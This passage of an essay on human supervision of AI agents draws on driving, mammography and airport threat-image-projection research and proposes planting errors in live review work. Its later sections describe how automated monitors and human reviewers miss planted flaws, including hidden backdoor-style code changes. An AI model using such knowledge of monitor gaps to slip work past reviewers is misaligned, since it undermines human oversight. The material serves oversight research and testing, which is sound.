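The team disagreed about how detailed the agents' instructions should be. With sparse instructions, the agent chose its own method and did slightly worse in one small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run and risked giving away the solution, in which case success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. The same choice affects studies of supervisors. If a researcher writes every requirement into the request, participants can use it as a checklist, which they may not have when they write their own requests at work.

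Passi and Singh observed people who build tests for agents, know the right answers and have time to investigate. Their cases show how an agent can go wrong without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens or how many ordinary users would miss it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on this in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. When people gave a coding agent feedback based only on what its program visibly did, the agent never completed a full task, because different faults in the code could produce the same visible result. Once they could also see the code, the agent made progress again.

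If investigation is the hard part of supervising an AI agent, looking more often should help a supervisor much less than it helps a driver. The supervisor's success should depend more on knowing what to look for.

### What the evidence favours

Existing evidence supports both predictions, but for different kinds of error. Paid testers of Claude Code refused a plainly dangerous command less often late in a session than early in it. They needed little expertise to recognise the danger, so the decline looks like the fading attention seen in cars and factories. However, testers with long sessions may have differed from those who stopped earlier, and the result comes from one company's product.

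Evidence on silent programming defects supports the other prediction. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers nearly always did some checking but left most of the defects in place, and that advanced programmers did better than beginners. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a small test in which expert reviewers looked directly at reports about cyber threats and judged deliberately false ones to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

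Research on cars is therefore a reasonable guide to how an agent supervisor's vigilance will change over time, but not to how many errors she will catch. It may also suggest the wrong remedy, such as an alarm that prompts her to look. An alarm can direct drivers' attention to the road, where they can see the hazard, but an employee prompted to check an itinerary can't see from it that the visa rule changed last month.

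Organisations also need to record more than approvals, since a reviewer can reject the right number of outputs but the wrong ones. According to the survey of research agents, when scientists sign off an agent's hypotheses, code or drafts, a record of their acceptances and rejections gives no evidence that they could tell good work from bad.

### Tasks that outlast the study

Most laboratory sessions last about an hour, but agents can work for hours or days. Even a short task may produce a lot of text to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A task that produced a hundred times as much text would take 50 hours to read, so its supervisor would have to rely on a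 summary or a sample.

A participant in a one-hour study still remembers what she asked for when the result arrives, but someone who returns to an agent after two days may not, and the agent may have changed its plan in the meantime. Early errors also become harder to fix over time. If an agent organising a conference gets the date wrong in its first hour, correcting it promptly may mean changing one room booking, while correcting it two days later may mean changing 40 flights.

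Short studies rarely measure this delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes dividing it into the time from the agent's action to an automated monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a repair. It also reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so people may see only what a monitor selects. If so, participants who read everything the agent did in an experiment are doing a different job from real supervisors.

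Researchers can study long tasks without keeping people in a laboratory for days. They could give participants an agent's work from the previous two days and ask them to take over, or have them check on a running agent for ten minutes every morning for a week. The week-long design would also give participants time to forget things between checks, as people supervising agents do in practice.

### Radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

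Reading screening mammograms resembles reviewing an agent's output. Radiologists sit at a screen, most cases are fine, and nothing alerts them to a fault. They are in no danger themselves and may not learn for years that they missed something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas laboratory search tasks typically include a target in half of the images.

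In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read at work, mixed with some that none of them had seen. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. If the same is true of people who review AI agents' work, laboratory studies would underestimate how well they do on the job.

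Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found signs of the opposite. Ten expert readers tended to score higher on test sets than they had on the same images at work, although the differences in the share of cancers they caught were not significant. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had help from detection software in the clinic but not in the laboratory. They gave their own readers similar information in both settings. When they withheld earlier images of the same women, the readers' agreement with the clinical decisions fell.

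The choice of images may explain part of the improvement. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught at work and ten the reader had missed, so the catch rate at work on these images was about 50% by design. A reader who normally catches more than half of cancers would tend to do better on a second attempt without having improved. Researchers who build a test from errors that supervisors missed at work will face the same problem.

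Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) made a more direct comparison in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

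| | Ordinary work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The values of $d'$ and $c$ follow from the published error rates. The radiologists needed more evidence to flag a case at work than in the laboratory, a difference of about three times its standard error. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases at work, but that difference is less than one and a half times its standard error. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was visible enough for at least one of the six readers to find it in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

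The rarity of cancer is the most likely explanation for the extra misses, though the settings differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation caused them, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they thought the patients were real. The clinical figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, so the true share missed could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

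These studies give no standard way to convert the share of faults people catch in the laboratory into the share they would catch at work. People can perform better or worse in the laboratory, depending on their tools, the share of faulty cases and how the researcher chose those cases. Studies of agent supervision therefore need to give participants the same search tools, past records and colleagues to consult as they have at work.

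### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports routinely plant errors in live work. Their X-ray machines insert images of bombs, guns and knives into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. The officers know about the system but not when the next image will appear.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They also had results from more than 1,000 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

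Even so, the officers caught 79% of the real threats but a larger share of the projected ones. In simulator researchers' terms, the projected images had relative but not absolute validity. An airport can use them to compare groups of officers, but it shouldn't expect an officer who catches 90% of projected threats to catch 90% of real ones.

Measuring an individual takes a lot of planted threats. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, as long as officers caught fewer than 90% of them. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long should have

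$$r_2=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

With 20 threats instead of 100, $k$ is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.32, so luck accounts for most of the differences between officers. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training.

This airport inserted threats into 2.9% of images, so an officer had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them. At the same rate, someone who reviews 40 code changes a day would need 86 working days to see 100 planted errors, and an employee who approves 20 trips a week would need more than three years. An employer can use planted errors to measure how well a travel department catches mistakes, but can rarely use them to rank its members fairly.

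Planted images can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers inspect images from a large European airport. About one in six of the planted threats looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Only the odd angles made threats easier to find, and the effect was small. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

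Inspecting bags is still simpler than reviewing an agent's work. Airport officers have the evidence in one picture, while an agent can also give its reviewer a persuasive explanation of what it did. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules also limit officers to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how performance changes over longer periods.

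### Planting errors in live agent work

Planting errors in reviewers' normal work could give studies of AI agents both the control of a laboratory and the realism of a workplace. The researcher knows where the errors are and chooses their type and timing, while the reviewers have their usual tools, workload and reasons to care. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

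Testing only the reviewers, and not the monitors, can overstate the share of flaws a company catches. Suppose monitors flag 80% of planted flaws, and reviewers see only flagged work and recognise half of the flaws they see. The company then catches $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of the flaws, but a study that tested only the reviewers would report 50%.

Planting errors may also be the only way to discover that a monitor doesn't work. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports a test on 120 generated bundles of financial audit documents, 100 of which contained a planted error. The monitoring results for those 100 were statistically indistinguishable from the results for the 20 clean bundles. With real documents, nobody could have made this comparison, because nobody would have known which bundles contained errors.

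To plant an error, a researcher can invent a whole task or, more simply, alter a real result. If the agent has booked a hotel for the 3rd, the researcher can change the date in the summary to the 4th. But a careful reviewer will open the booking page, see the 3rd, and conclude that only the summary is wrong. The error therefore has to be the same everywhere she might look, including in the agent's answers. Holding back a real booking for the test may also inconvenience a traveller.

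An invented task avoids these problems. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and identity numbers and suitable medical histories. A travel department could receive a request from an invented employee, with matching booking pages and a matching agent log. This works for people who review a shared queue, but not for someone who checks only her own trips, since she knows where she is going. The researcher should also include invented tasks without errors. Otherwise the study can't measure false alarms, and reviewers may learn that an unfamiliar name means an error.

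Live planting needs stronger safeguards than a sandbox because a missed error could reach someone.

| Danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A planted error reaches a customer or a live system | Block the invented task from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides |
| Someone loses track of what is planted | Keep a register that a second person checks, and stop planting if the register fails |
| The planted error distracts from a genuine one in the same work | Remove the planted error and have the reviewer check the work again |
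| Reviewers recognise planted errors | Test them on colleagues first and replace them regularly |
| Errors start to seem common | Plant few of them, and report the planted and natural rates |
| Reviewers feel tricked or fear for their jobs | Get their consent beforehand, and agree on who will see individual scores |

The study by Evans and colleagues and the European airport already used several of these safeguards. In the study, all 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and the hospital kept the planted cases out of its official reports. At the airport, officers learned immediately whether a suspected threat was a projection, and if it was, they inspected the bag again without it. Buser and colleagues warn that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected threat. Someone reviewing an agent's work could make the same mistake if the company tells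 her too readily that a suspicious booking was not a test.

Researchers should plant dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug dose or an instruction to delete customer records, only in a sandbox, because a technical fault during live work could let them take effect. A company can use less dangerous errors to test the sandbox itself, by giving comparable groups of reviewers the same errors there and at work. If reviewers catch 80% in the sandbox and 55% at work, the company knows roughly how much the sandbox overstates their ability to catch similar errors at work.

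### Deciding how far a result applies

The following procedure helps to judge whether a published result applies to a particular use of AI agents. In this example, a company wants to know whether praising its new AI travel agent will make staff miss more errors. The published result comes from a driving experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which six of 20 drivers hit an obstacle after a favourable introduction to an automated car, and none did after a cautious one.

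1. **State what the study measured.** Drivers who heard the favourable introduction looked at the road less and took control later. The study did not measure how well anyone investigated a plausible mistake.
2. **Describe the new setting.** Thirty employees will each approve about 20 trips a week, using company money, for at least a year.
3. **Decide what the result has to provide.** To choose between two introductions, the company needs only the direction of the effect. To budget for wrong bookings, it needs a catch rate, which the driving study cannot provide.
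4. **Identify the likely mechanism.** The favourable introduction probably raised trust, and drivers then watched less. Employees could also check less, so this mechanism is plausible for the travel agent.
5. **Compare the features that affect the mechanism.** Looking up was enough to reveal the obstacle, but opening a booking page may not be enough to reveal a wrong visa rule. The introduction may therefore matter more for wrong dates than for visa rules. Staff also face no bodily risk, which could make them easier to lull.
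6. **Compare experience and error rates.** The drivers had only one session after the introduction. Staff will have months of experience with the agent, and the effect of a first impression on trust in the pet-feeding robot had mostly faded after one imagined week. The company should expect the largest effect early on.
7. **Look for evidence from a closer job.** A study of people who approve an agent's work should count for more than another driving study, and the company should look for results that contradict the prediction as well as those that support it.
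8. **Choose how much to carry over.** A number should carry over only if the task, the people, the errors and their frequency are all similar. If only the mechanism is shared, the direction is a reasonable working assumption. If the mechanism is doubtful too, the result is no more than an idea to test. Here, the company can reasonably assume that a balanced introduction is safer, but not that it will prevent 30% of failures.
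9. **Test the assumption where a mistake would be costly.** The company could randomly assign introductions and plant the same errors in both groups' work. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% would take about 93 planted errors in each group, and more if each person sees several, because one person's results tend to be alike. With 15 employees in each group, everyone would have to see at least six or seven. The company would therefore need to spread them over several months, by which time the introduction may no longer matter, or recruit more people and run the test in a sandbox.
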